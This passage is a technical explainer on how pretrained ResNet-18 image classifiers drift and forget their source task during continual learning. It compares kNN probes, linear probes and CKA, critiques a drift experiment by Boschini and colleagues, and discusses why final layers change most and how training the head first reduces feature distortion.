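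A layer can score above 0.5% without having learned anything. Baldock and colleagues built kNN probes throughout ResNet-18s and other networks, starting with the raw pixels. For some typical-looking images, the vote based on pixels matched the trained network's final prediction. The same layer's score in an untrained network is a more useful baseline. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this kind of control for a different probe, which reconstructs a layer's input.

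### Settings that change the score

In *Rethinking Nearest Neighbors for Visual Classification*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the probe's settings affect its accuracy. They used the probe to identify 200 species of bird from the features of a ResNet-50, a deeper version of the ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet. Guessing would again give 0.5%.

| Choice | Options | kNN accuracy |
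|---|---|---|
| Pooling, last block | Maximum of each channel | 63.67% |
| | Average of each channel | 55.07% |
| | None | 47.96% |
| Similarity measure, last block | Euclidean distance | 63.67% |
| | Cosine similarity | 63.33% |
| Block, with maximum pooling | 1 | 6.23% |
| | 2 | 9.51% |
| | 3 | 19.26% |
| | 4 | 35.47% |
| | 5 | 63.67% |

Pooling made a difference of nearly 16 percentage points. Without it, the probe compares each channel position by position, so a bird on the left of one photo can look unlike the same bird on the right of another. Average pooling is the natural choice for Layer 4 of a ResNet-18, because the head receives those averages. There is no equally natural choice for the other stages, but pooling also greatly reduces the computation the probe needs there.

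The probe is less informative about early layers. Block 1 scored only 6% with no fine-tuning, so further training could hardly lower it. If an early layer's score stays flat, that may mean only that the layer never separated the classes well. Bird species were not this network's source task, but early layers are likely to score poorly on source classes too.

The distance measure hardly mattered in this test, because Jia and colleagues first scaled each image's activations to the same length. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so both measures pick the same neighbours. Without the scaling, they can disagree completely. Suppose we shrink the first feature in the four-image example and then add 10 to every image's second feature. Adding 10 doesn't change the Euclidean distances, so accuracy stays at 0%. But the angle at the origin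 is now only 0.35 degrees between images 1 and 2, compared with 3.1 degrees between images 1 and 3, and cosine similarity gives 100% accuracy.

Researchers can also rescale each feature across images, so that features with large values don't dominate the distances. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) found that normalising features had no significant effect on some networks but helped others a lot, especially those trained to fill in hidden parts of images. However, rescaling can hide drift. If we divided each feature by its standard deviation at every checkpoint, the four images would have the same activations before and after the first feature shrank, and no probe could detect the change.

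The best k depends on the number of reference images per class. With k = 3 in the four-image example, each image's neighbours are one image from its own class and two from the other, so accuracy is 0% even before fine-tuning. *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (2022) uses 200 neighbours for ImageNet, but no more than 50 for datasets of birds, cars and other fine-grained categories, which have too few images per class. The exact value often matters little between these extremes. Baldock and colleagues used k = 30 and found that accuracy was insensitive to k over a wide range.

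Weighting the votes by distance allows a larger k. Jia and colleagues estimate the probability of class c as

p(c) = sum of exp(−d/τ) over the neighbours in class c / sum of exp(−d/τ) over all k neighbours

where d is the squared distance to a neighbour and τ, the temperature, controls how quickly a neighbour's influence fades. With τ = 0.06, a neighbour whose squared distance is 0.06 greater than another's counts 37% as much. Their best setting for the birds was k = 128, although the dataset has only about 30 training images per species.

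If k stays fixed, changing the size of the reference set also changes the fraction of it that counts as neighbours. Twenty neighbours are 0.2% of 10,000 reference images but only 0.02% of 100,000. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect for a related measure, the share of nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. With k fixed, this measure compares the representations over shorter distances in a larger sample, so two networks can agree in a small sample and disagree in a large one.

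Researchers comparing different networks often tune these settings. *Less Is More* (2026), a study of satellite images, uses validation images to choose k, the pooling and the distance separately for each dataset. In a study of drift, choosing them once on the pretrained network and keeping them for every checkpoint is safer, because otherwise a change in the score could come from the settings. Boschini and colleagues don't state their k, distance, pooling or reference set, so their absolute kNN accuracies are hard to compare with those from other studies. The trend over the stream is still informative if they kept the settings fixed.

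### Output accuracy and linear probes

Output accuracy can fall only because the old head no longer fits the features, as happens when the features swap in the four-image example. Hess and colleagues point out that two networks can both have chance-level output accuracy even though one has a much better representation.

A linear probe avoids this problem by replacing the head. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it to study the layers of a trained network, and found that classes became easier to separate with a linear classifier at each deeper layer. To measure forgetting, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, train one linear classifier on the frozen features from an earlier checkpoint and another on those from a later checkpoint,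 using the same labelled data each time. The drop in test accuracy is the representation forgetting:

representation forgetting = accuracy(W_a, f_a) − accuracy(W_b, f_b)

Here f_a and f_b are the features at the two checkpoints, and W_a and W_b are the best linear classifiers for them. For the source task, f_a comes from the pretrained network, and both accuracies are measured on source images.

The linear probe learns a weight for each feature-class pair, so it can amplify small but useful features and ignore large, unhelpful ones. *Unsupervised learning for concept detection in medical images* (2018) describes this as learning a separate distance measure for each label, whereas kNN uses a fixed one.

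Because of this flexibility, the linear probe's score depends partly on how well the probe was trained. Hess and colleagues trained theirs for 100 passes through the data, cutting the learning rate three times, and a different schedule could give a different score. Overfitting is also a risk because a linear probe can have so many weights, about 13 million for the 200 Tiny ImageNet classes when it uses the unpooled activations of Layer 1.

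Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some prefer simple probes, because a high score is then more likely to reflect what the layer encodes than what the probe can compute. Others want the most powerful probe available, because a weak one underestimates how much information a layer holds. There is a good case for using simple probes to study specificity, since a powerful enough classifier might recover the source classes from a layer that had barely processed the image.

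A linear probe can also miss information that kNN finds. Suppose many images cluster tightly around each of the four points in our example, with one class at two diagonally opposite corners and the other class at the remaining two. No straight line separates the classes, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four corners right, or 75%. Each image's nearest neighbours are in its own corner, so kNN scores 100%.

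A linear probe usually scores higher than a kNN probe. On ImageNet, Jia and colleagues got 72.65% with weighted kNN and 76.01% with a linear classifier, using features from a ResNet-50 trained with labels. The gap was wider for a ResNet-50 trained without labels using MoCo v3, at 68.51% against 73.88%. But kNN scored higher on one vision transformer trained with labels, at 77.27% against 75.70%. The gap therefore depends on the network and how it was trained, and it could change during fine-tuning.

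The two probes usually give similar rankings of networks by feature quality. Marks and colleagues compared 26 networks pretrained without labels and found a rank correlation of 0.99 between kNN and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet after normalising the features. But in *Masked Swingers*, Fuller, Lowe and colleagues (2026) found an exception when they compared a standard method of training networks to reconstruct hidden parts of images with their own variant, Half-Swingers. After 800 passes through ImageNet, Half-Swingers scored 4.2 points higher with kNN but slightly lower with a linear probe (63.9% against 65.0%).

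Hess and colleagues provide more direct evidence about forgetting. They repeated their main analyses with a kNN probe, using k = 20 and all the training data as the reference set. The trends matched those from linear probes, but absolute accuracy was lower. This gives some support to Boschini and colleagues' use of kNN, because both groups studied ResNet-18s. However, in their main analyses, Hess and colleagues trained networks from scratch and measured forgetting of tasks in the stream, so their results don't establish that the two probes would show the same trends for a pretrained network's source task.

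### What the probes find in the four images

The next table adds both probes to the earlier results for the four images. The kNN probe uses k = 1 and leaves out the image it is classifying. The linear probe is the best possible one for them.

| Change to the four images | CKA | Old head | kNN probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First feature shrinks tenfold | 0.20 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
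| Features swap | 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Second feature disappears | 0.994 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Image 4 moves very far to the left | 0.37 | 100% | 75% | 100% |

When the first feature shrinks, its sign still gives the class of every image, so a linear probe can reach 100%. The kNN probe fails because the second feature, which is unrelated to the class, now accounts for most of the distance between images. A fall in kNN accuracy therefore means that class differences no longer dominate the distances, though the layer may still encode the class.

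The fall in k-nearest-neighbour accuracy still fits lost specificity, because the layer no longer groups images by source class, even though a new classifier could still tell the classes apart.

In the last row, image 3 gets the wrong label because the only other image in its class has moved away from it. With hundreds of reference images per class, one outlier would barely change the kNN score.

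### Reading CKA and kNN accuracy together

When neighbours vote equally, kNN depends only on which reference images are closest, so its score stays the same if the distances between images keep the same order. CKA also depends on the sizes of the distances, and Shi and colleagues show that a distortion which preserves the order of all the distances can bring CKA close to zero.

For example, suppose a layer with at least three features spreads the four images until they are almost equally far apart, while keeping the original order of the distances. Each image is still slightly closer to its classmate than to the others, so kNN accuracy stays at 100%, but CKA falls to about 0.64. With 1,000 images that varied along about ten effective dimensions, the same kind of change would reduce ordinary CKA to about 0.10.

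It is unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning does this. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, two networks trained with different objectives can learn the same order of distances while their CKA stays below 1. But several of the theory's predictions failed in trained networks that didn't meet its assumptions.

Accuracy is also a less strict measure than the neighbour overlap that Shi and colleagues study. Fine-tuning could replace all 20 of an image's nearest neighbours with other images from the same class, which would reduce the overlap to zero without affecting the vote.

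The table gives a possible cause for each combination of scores. "High" kNN accuracy means accuracy close to the pretrained network's at the same layer, since an early layer may have scored poorly even before fine-tuning.

| CKA with the pretrained layer | kNN accuracy on source images | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The layer barely changed, or its features only changed places |
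| High | Low | Small features that separated the source classes shrank or disappeared |
| Low | High | The distances changed but kept their order, or a whole class moved far from the others |
| Low | Low | Large features that separated the source classes shrank or disappeared |

The second row is the easiest to overlook if CKA is the only measure. In the four-image example, CKA hardly falls when the second feature disappears. But if that feature determined the class and many images clustered around each point, kNN accuracy would fall from 100% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

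When kNN accuracy is low, a linear probe can help distinguish a feature that has shrunk from one that has disappeared. In this example, a linear probe could still reach 100% accuracy if the second feature had shrunk to a hundredth of its size, but no classifier could do better than guessing from that layer if the feature had disappeared.

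## What did the experiment on a pretrained ResNet-18 find?

Boschini and colleagues designed their drift experiment to demonstrate a benefit of pretraining. Mehta and colleagues had already found that a network forgets less of a task stream if it starts from pretrained weights. To study the same effect differently, Boschini and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 from pretrained weights and another from random weights, and measured how far each moved from its starting point.

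The pretrained network did stay closer to its starting point, but its last stage still changed a lot, and its later features became worse at separating the source classes. Boschini and colleagues concluded that the network forgets its pretraining, and that only the first task in the stream fully benefits from it. Their measurements support the first conclusion fairly well but hardly test the second.

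### Training the two networks

Boschini and colleagues shrank the Tiny ImageNet images to 32×32 pixels to match CIFAR-100, because features learned from larger images don't transfer easily to smaller ones. They divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. The drift experiment used the same settings as the paper's main experiments on this sequence of tasks.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 200 passes through Tiny ImageNet |
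| Training on each stream task | 50 passes |
| Batch size | 64 |
| Learning rate with experience replay | 0.01, cut tenfold after 35 and 45 passes |
| Replay buffer | 500 or 2,000 images |

Each task has 5,000 training images, so 50 passes take about 4,000 training steps. Counting repeats, the network was trained on 2.5 million current-task images over the whole stream, compared with 20 million images during pretraining.

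Boschini and colleagues trained experience replay with a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for plain fine-tuning. It was the lowest rate of all the methods they compared on this stream in the class-incremental setting, and they chose it by testing several values on a held-out tenth of the training data. Higher learning rates usually move a network further, so the drift they measured may be milder than the other methods would produce.

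The paper doesn't state which of the two buffer sizes was used for the drift experiment. By the end of the stream, a buffer of 500 images holds about five per class and a buffer of 2,000 holds about 20. The larger buffer reduced forgetting considerably, with accuracy on an earlier task falling an average of 47 percentage points from its peak, compared with 65 points for the smaller buffer. But when the network was given each image's task, final accuracy was 87.59% with the larger buffer and 85.98% with the smaller one. The features therefore probably separated classes within a task about equally well, though they could still have drifted by different amounts.

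During the first task, the buffer can only contain images from that task, so the features drift essentially as they would in ordinary fine-tuning on ten classes. The buffer size matters more from the second task onwards, when there are earlier tasks for replay to protect.

### How far each stage moved

After each of the ten tasks, Boschini and colleagues compared each stage's representation with the one it had at the start, and plotted the difference as 1 − CKA. For the pretrained network, they also plotted the accuracy of a kNN probe on the source data.

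In the network that started from random weights, all four stages moved far from their starting point. CKA was already very low after the first task.

The pretrained network changed much less than the random one, except in Layer 4. Two versions of the paper describe this slightly differently. In one, the first layers change very little and "only" the last stage changes significantly. In the other, Boschini and colleagues describe limited changes throughout the network except in Layer 4, which still moved less than it did in the random network. The second version's more cautious description of Layer 3 turns out to be important.

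The kNN probe's accuracy on the source data fell steadily at Layers 3 and 4 as the stream went on. Boschini and colleagues don't discuss its accuracy at Layers 1 and 2, so their only evidence that those layers kept their pretrained features is the CKA score.

The paper presents these results in a chart, without a table of values, so the direction of each trend is clearer than its size. Co-author Giovanni Bellitto reprinted the chart in a doctoral thesis. The axis for kNN accuracy stops at 25%, so the probe apparently never labelled more than a quarter of the source images correctly, though guessing would give only 0.5%. The axis for 1 − CKA runs from 0 to 1, so a fall of five percentage points in kNN accuracy takes up as much height as a change of 0.2 in CKA, which makes the two trends hard to compare by eye.

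Sampling error is unlikely to explain a steady fall over ten tasks. If the probe classified all 10,000 validation images, the standard error of an accuracy near 20% would be 0.4 percentage points. Differences between training runs could be larger, because a different random seed or class order might change how much each stage drifts. Boschini and colleagues don't report how many runs the chart represents.

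### How quickly the source task was lost

Boschini and colleagues write that the network "swiftly" forgot the source task as it focused on the first task, in one version of the paper, or on the "initial" tasks, in the other. The chart's caption, however, describes a "steady decrease" in kNN accuracy.

Both descriptions could be right, since accuracy might drop sharply during the first task and then fall more slowly. To check this, we would need the probe's accuracy on the pretrained network before the stream began, but the chart's legend lists readings only after each of the ten tasks. If the kNN results follow the same legend, the chart can't show how much accuracy the network lost during task 1, when Boschini and colleagues say the swift forgetting took place.

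CKA doesn't have this problem because the distance is zero by definition before the stream starts, so the distance after task 1 measures all of the first task's drift. However, rapid drift doesn't necessarily mean rapid forgetting.

"Catastrophically" is also stronger than the evidence supports, because it suggests that little of the source task survived. Some class information may have survived in features too small for the kNN probe to detect, and Boschini and colleagues didn't report results from a linear probe.

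### From drift to lost benefits

The argument that follows from these results has several steps. The table separates what Boschini and colleagues measured from what they inferred.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The last stage drifts more than the others | Measured with CKA |
| It has to change this much to fit the new classes | Inferred |
| This change makes the network forget the source task | kNN accuracy falls, but the cause is inferred |
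| Later tasks start further from the pretrained state | Measured with CKA |
| Only the first task takes full advantage of pretraining | Inferred |
| Later classes would also have benefited from the lost features | Inferred |

They infer the second step from the drift itself, but a network can change more than it needs to. Gradient descent follows whatever direction lowers the error on the current batch, even if a smaller change would have worked equally well. A direct test would freeze Layer 4, or penalise its drift, and measure how well the network still learned CIFAR-100. The paper's proposed method keeps selected activations close to their pretrained values and improves accuracy, so some of the drift was probably avoidable.

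The claim about the first task is partly a guess. Task 1 starts from the pretrained network and task 2 starts from the network task 1 produced, but this doesn't show that task 2 gets less help. Task 1 adapts the network to ten classes of CIFAR-100 images, and the adapted features could be more useful for the next ten classes than the original Tiny ImageNet features were.

To test whether drift makes new classes harder to learn, one could train on the tenth task twice, once from the original pretrained weights and once from the weights left by the first nine tasks. If the network learned the new classes better from the original weights, the drift would have hurt its ability to learn them. The drift experiment did not include this comparison.

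In one version of the paper, Boschini and colleagues write that it "seems" that only the first task takes full advantage of pretraining, but they drop the qualification in the other version. In the doctoral thesis *Rehearsal-Based Methods for Continual Learning*, Boschini (2023) calls the study "a simple preliminary experiment" and writes in a caption that later tasks "may not benefit" from the pretrained features. The drift results can't support a much stronger claim than that.

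### The fall at Layer 3

The results at Layer 3 don't fit the explanation that the source task was lost because the last stage, Layer 4, had to change. Images pass through Layer 3 before Layer 4, so Layer 4's weights don't affect Layer 3's activations. Any drop in kNN accuracy at Layer 3 must therefore come from Layer 3 or the layers before it, which changed only a little according to the CKA scores.

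One possible explanation for the discrepancy between the two measurements is that the features that separated the source classes at Layer 3 were too small to affect CKA much. If so, CKA understated the damage to the middle of the network.

The kNN probe and CKA may also have used different images. The probe used the source data, Tiny ImageNet, but Boschini and colleagues don't say which images they used for CKA. CIFAR-100 would have been a natural choice because they also applied CKA to the random network, which had no source task. If they used CIFAR-100, layer 3's responses to those images could have stayed much the same while its responses to Tiny ImageNet images changed more. Replay could encourage this because it keeps showing the network CIFAR-100 images but no Tiny ImageNet images.

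Or perhaps both changes at Layer 3 were small. A slight fall in accuracy would be compatible with a slight fall in CKA, but the Layer 3 results would then add little to the case for catastrophic forgetting, which would depend mostly on Layer 4.

The fall at Layer 4 is also hard to attribute to changes in Layer 4 itself. Boschini and colleagues write about changing parameters, but they measured activations. Some of the drift may come from small changes in Layers 1 to 3 that Layer 4 amplifies.

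A test like Kalb and Beyerer's could separate drift caused by changes in Layer 4 from drift caused by changes in Layers 1 to 3. It would feed activations from the fine-tuned Layers 1 to 3 into the original pretrained Layer 4. If the output stayed close to the pretrained network's, most of the drift would come from changes in Layer 4.

A full record of the weights would not capture every change in the network, because the normalisation steps also keep running averages of the activations during training and use them at test time. On a stream of CIFAR-100 images, these averages come to reflect CIFAR-100, so a stage's response to a Tiny ImageNet photo could change even if none of its weights did.

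### What the random network contributes

The chart's caption calls the drift in both networks "forgetting of the initialization", but only the pretrained network had learned anything to forget. The randomly initialized network had to move away from its starting weights to learn at all, so its large drift is a sign of learning. Drift in the pretrained network could mean that it lost useful features.

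The comparison does support a more modest claim, close to what Boschini and colleagues set out to show, that a network starting with useful features can learn the stream without changing its early layers much. This doesn't mean the pretrained network will forget less of the stream, because a network can stay close to its starting point and still forget the tasks it has learned since.

The random network isn't a good standard for judging the drift in Layer 4 either. The comparison shows that Layer 4 moved less than it would have in training from scratch, which would probably be true of almost any useful starting point. Two networks pretrained with different seeds would be a better comparison.

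The random network is more useful as a check on the upward bias in ordinary CKA. By the earlier estimate, this bias could keep 1 − CKA as low as about 0.13 for unrelated Layer 1 features, even with 10,000 images. But the random network had very low CKA at every stage, including Layer 1, so the calculation Boschini and colleagues used could evidently detect a large change in an early layer.

This makes it much less likely that the pretrained network's early layers only looked stable because of the bias. A smaller bias is still possible, because features in a pretrained network may be more or less correlated than those in a random one. But the contrast between the two networks at Layer 1 is some of the best evidence in the chart that pretrained early layers really change less.

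The experiment's result is closer to that of Kornblith and colleagues, who found that CKA clearly distinguishes trained early layers from untrained ones, than to that of Davari and colleagues.

### Missing comparisons

Boschini and colleagues argue that forgetting the source task is harmful because the new tasks arrive in sequence. A network trained on all the new classes at once also forgets its pretraining, they write, but this does little harm because the network can find features that suit all of them. This is plausible, but the chart doesn't include a network trained on all 100 classes at once.

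That comparison would help show whether sequential training causes the drift. If joint training changed Layer 4 just as much, most of the drift would come from switching from Tiny ImageNet to CIFAR-100, and the large drop in accuracy between joint training and replay would need another explanation. If joint training changed Layer 4 much less, sequential training would be a more likely cause of the drift.

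The chart also omits plain fine-tuning without replay. Replay might restrain drift by making the network keep features that work for several tasks. But Boschini and colleagues also raise the possibility that a method that protects the stream tasks could lose the benefits of pretraining faster than plain fine-tuning. The drift results don't show which happens, because they cover only one training method.

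Elsewhere in the paper, Boschini and colleagues also attribute the low class-incremental accuracy of elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting to rapid forgetting of the pretrained features, though they don't report drift for either method. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and Learning without Forgetting trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs. But Learning without Forgetting reached 86.19% on Split CIFAR-100 when the task was identified for each image, slightly above replay with 500 stored images. Its low class-incremental score of 10.83% therefore seems to come largely from trouble choosing between tasks, and is weak evidence that it had lost its pretrained features.

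The choice of source task could also affect how much the network changes. The paper gives accuracy results for a ResNet-18 pretrained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and then trained on Split CIFAR-100. Features for reading digits are presumably less useful for recognising animals and vehicles, so more of the network might have to change. Repeating the CKA analysis on that network would test this, but Boschini and colleagues report drift only for the network pretrained on Tiny ImageNet.

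### Repeating the experiment

Boschini and colleagues released their training code with instructions for launching a run and downloading the pretrained weights, but not for the CKA or kNN analysis. Someone repeating the experiment would have to choose the images, the CKA estimator and the probe's settings, and might get different values even from the same checkpoints.

A more informative version of the experiment with pretrained weights would need little extra training. It could run the kNN probe on all four stages before the stream as well as after each task, which would show how much of the source task the network lost during task 1. It could also calculate CKA separately for Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100 images, to show whether Layer 3 stayed stable on the images that the probe classified less accurately.

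## Why do the final layers drift most?

The main reason the final layers drift most seems to be that the early layers already compute features that suit the new task, so training changes those layers little. The late layers have to change more, and a new, randomly initialised head makes them change more than they need to.

The table lists four explanations, which could all be partly true. The last one follows from the network's structure, because each stage's activations depend on every stage before it.

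| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| Early features already suit the new task | Freeze the early stages. The network should learn the new task about as well. |
| Late features encode the old classes, so training has to replace them | Freeze the late stages too. The network should learn the new task worse. |
| A new random head sends large, badly directed gradients into the layers nearest to it | Train the head alone first. The backbone should then change less. |
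| Small changes in every stage add up with depth | Put the old late stages back on top of the changed early ones. The output should still be poor. |

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu ran versions of all four tests in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained networks first on a source task of five CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) and then on the other five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). The networks were VGG, a plain stack of convolutions; a ResNet-18 with half the usual number of channels; and DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

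Each half had its own head, and the researchers kept the first one, so they could measure output accuracy on the source task directly. But the source task had only five classes, compared with 200 in Tiny ImageNet, so the features learned from it may be less general.

### Freezing the early stages

Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks on the first half of the classes, then froze the lowest stages and trained only the rest of the network on the second half. In all three kinds of network, this barely affected accuracy on the new classes.

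The freezing test shows that the network didn't need whatever changes ordinary training made to its early stages. CKA can't show this, because a high score for an early stage means only that its representation changed little overall, and even a small change could have been essential for the new task.

Freezing the early stages would make no difference if the gradients that reached them were too weak to change them, even if better early features existed. The lack of a difference therefore doesn't show that the early features were ideal. Yosinski and colleagues' result makes it less likely that better features existed for the first two layers, which did almost as well as layers trained on the new classes.

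The test also provides little evidence about forgetting, because it measures accuracy on the new task. An early version of *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* takes the result to illustrate that the lowest layers don't change during training on the second task, but a layer can change a lot even when learning the new task doesn't require it to.

The evidence that late features must be replaced is more mixed. The VGG chart's axis runs from 60% to 80%, so freezing more stages evidently lowered accuracy somewhat. But even with all five stages frozen, the network seems to have scored around 60% or more on the new classes, where guessing gives 20%, so features learned for aeroplanes and cats were quite useful for ships and dogs.

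Some of the lost accuracy may also come from a cause unrelated to the old classes. Freezing can break the co-adaptation that Yosinski and colleagues found between neighbouring layers. In their experiment, training the copied layers too removed the resulting drop. This effect should matter less in the CIFAR-10 experiment, where the upper stages kept their trained weights and only the head was new.

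There is separate evidence that late layers are closely tied to the classes they learned. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, found that the average features of different classes gradually separate from the variation within classes as depth increases. Features therefore probably don't stop being reusable at any single layer. Papyan didn't study continual learning, though, and features organised around old classes can still help with new ones.

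### Putting the old late stages back

After training the network on the second half of the classes, Ramasesh and colleagues restored some of its stages to their earlier weights and tested it on the first half again. Restoring the highest stages raised accuracy on the first half much more than restoring the same number of the lowest stages.

This is evidence against the idea that late drift is mostly inherited from the early stages. If small changes in the early stages had scrambled the input to the late ones, the old late stages would have performed badly on top of the changed early stages. But they could evidently still use much of what those stages produced.

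CKA can't separate these possibilities or show whether the change affected the network's answers. The reset does both, but it favours the highest stages because restoring them also restores their match with the old head. When only the lowest stages are restored, the features going into that head are still changed.

A third experiment removed this advantage by allowing retraining. The researchers froze the lower stages at their new weights, reset the upper stages to their old ones, and retrained the upper stages on the first half. Retraining only the last few stages restored nearly all the original accuracy. The lower stages had therefore kept the information that the upper stages needed, even if the old upper stages couldn't use it without retraining.

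But retraining used the old task's labelled images, so the upper stages could have relearned the classes from general-purpose features. The result shows that the lower stages remained useful for the source task, but not that they had preserved anything specific to it.

In some cases, accuracy ended up higher than before the second task. Extra training on the first half could explain that, but the researchers controlled for it in a related experiment. They trained one network on the first half for 270 passes, and another for 90 passes on the first half, 90 on the second and 90 on the first again. With ResNet, the second network did better on the first half despite only 180 passes on it, and the improvement was smaller with VGG. Changes to the early stages can therefore sometimes help the source task.

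Giving each task its own copy of the last two stages also recovered much of the lost accuracy in all three networks. The earlier stages were still shared and could change.

Ramasesh and colleagues found no sign that the weights in the late stages moved furthest. In the last layers, the cosine similarity between old and new weights was not noticeably lower, and the mean distance between them tended to be smaller.

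So a modest change to the later weights can do more damage than a similar change to earlier ones. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports a compatible result for networks fine-tuned on chest X-rays. It measures how critical each part of a network is, roughly by how narrow a valley of low error its weights lie in. The valleys narrowed towards the output, so the network tolerated less change in its later weights.

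### What a random head does to the features beneath it

At the start of fine-tuning, a random head makes large errors, and gradient descent lowers them by changing the head and the backbone at the same time. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, split the resulting change in an image's features into three parts. For a linear head, one training step changes the features z of image j by approximately

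Δz_j = (η / N) Σ_n K_jn Vᵀ (y_n − p_n)

Here η is the learning rate, N is the number of training images, and K_jn measures how strongly a backbone update for image n affects image j. V contains the head's weights. The last part is the error, where y_n has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p_n contains the predicted probabilities.

The gradients are large because the error is large. With ten classes and a head that gives each a probability of 10%, the error vector has length 0.95. If the head gives the correct class 90% and divides the rest equally, the length is 0.11, about a ninth as long.

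The gradients are badly directed because V is random. Each step moves the features in whatever directions reduce the error for that particular head, and these directions change as the head learns. Ren and colleagues found that the directions changed a lot early in fine-tuning if the head had no prior training, but very little if the head had first trained alone for 1,024 passes.

Kumar's team had already shown in a simpler model how this can damage good features. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed a network with two linear layers, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B is the backbone and v is the head. With squared error, the gradient for the backbone is

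∇_B L = 2v (prediction − target)ᵀ X

where each row of X is a training input. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient never changes the feature Bu. Fine-tuning changes the features in the directions covered by the new data and leaves them alone in all others. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

Suppose, for example, that each input is a pair of numbers and the backbone computes one feature, 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second. The correct output is twice this feature, so the pretrained backbone needs no change and the head only has to learn the weight 2. But in the new training data, the second number is always 0. The table shows where training ends if both layers learn at the same rate in very small steps.

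| Head's starting weight | Backbone's first weight (starts at 0.6) | Output for the input (0, 1) (should be 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, from training the head first | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 1.18 | 0.81 |
| −3 | −0.40 | −2.37 |

All three networks fit the training data perfectly. If the head starts at 0, the backbone's first weight nearly doubles while its second stays at 0.8. This raises the feature for the input (1, −1) from −0.2 to 0.38, so an old head that classified by sign would now misclassify it. If the head starts with the wrong sign, the first weight changes sign to compensate.

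The general result is a lower bound on the error for inputs from a different distribution:

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min × [ (cos θ / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ]

L_ood is the error on unfamiliar inputs, and σ_min is the smallest amount by which those inputs vary in any direction. θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions missing from the training data, k is the number of features, w contains the correct overall weights, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. The important quantity is φ, the mismatch between the starting head v₀ and the ideal head v*, where φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²|. φ is usually large when the starting head is random. The bound applies at every point in training, so early stopping can't avoid it.

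The head's starting size also matters. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) notes that a head with small initial weights can leave the backbone relatively unchanged, because most of the learning happens in the head. In the example, starting the head at 0 still distorted the feature because the head had to grow a lot. If the correct output were half the feature instead of twice the feature, the backbone's first weight would rise only from 0.6 to 0.73.

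### Training the head first

One remedy is to train the new head with the backbone frozen, then fine-tune everything. Ramasesh and colleagues tried this, training the head alone for zero, one, two or five passes first. With this head-only training, all three networks forgot less of the first half, and accuracy on the second half hardly changed. Learning the new classes therefore didn't require some of the damage that ordinary fine-tuning caused.

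They also compared the output of the new task's head before and after the whole network trained on that task.

| Network | CKA with no head-first training | CKA after five passes for the head alone |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.147 | 0.550 |
| ResNet | 0.183 | 0.673 |
| DenseNet | 0.162 | 0.700 |

These scores don't directly measure whether the backbone drifted less. Without head-first training, the comparison is between a random head and a trained one, which would differ even if the backbone stayed the same. The accuracy on the old classes is better evidence for the head's effect.

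Kumar and colleagues measured drift in the backbone of a ResNet-50 as the distance between its final features before and after fine-tuning. They used Living-17, which tests whether a network can recognise unfamiliar varieties of an animal, such as polar bears after training on black bears.

| Method | Mean change, familiar varieties | Mean change, unfamiliar varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0188 | 0.0167 |
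| Head first, then fine-tuning | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

Training the head first reduced the change by a factor of about 17 to 19, which suggests that the random head caused most of it. But the researchers picked the learning rate and stopping point separately for each method, so these may account for part of the difference.

The features of unfamiliar varieties changed less, as the theory predicts, but only about 11% less. In the linear model, features outside the directions of the training data don't change at all. Real networks share most of their weights across all images, and training on one set of images can evidently shift the features of others nearly as much. The features of source images could therefore drift a lot even if those images look quite different from the new ones.

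The accuracy results also mostly fit the theory. These are averages over six datasets for familiar data and ten for unfamiliar data.

| Method | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Training only the head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A frozen backbone did better than ordinary fine-tuning only when the pretrained features were good and the unfamiliar data differed greatly from the familiar data. With a weaker pretrained network, ordinary fine-tuning reached 71% accuracy on the unfamiliar animals, compared with 66% for the frozen backbone. Kumar and colleagues tested the new task on unfamiliar images and did not test the source task, so these accuracies are only indirect evidence about forgetting.

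Ren and colleagues later qualified the remedy, arguing that some change in the features is often useful and that training the head for too long before fine-tuning leaves too little error to produce that change. When they moved a network from ImageNet to STL-10, a smaller set of photographs, they got the best final accuracy by stopping the head's training before it converged.

They also swapped heads and backbones between small networks whose heads had trained alone for different lengths of time. Backbones that started with a random or barely trained head worked poorly with the other networks' heads, while those that started with better-trained heads were largely interchangeable.

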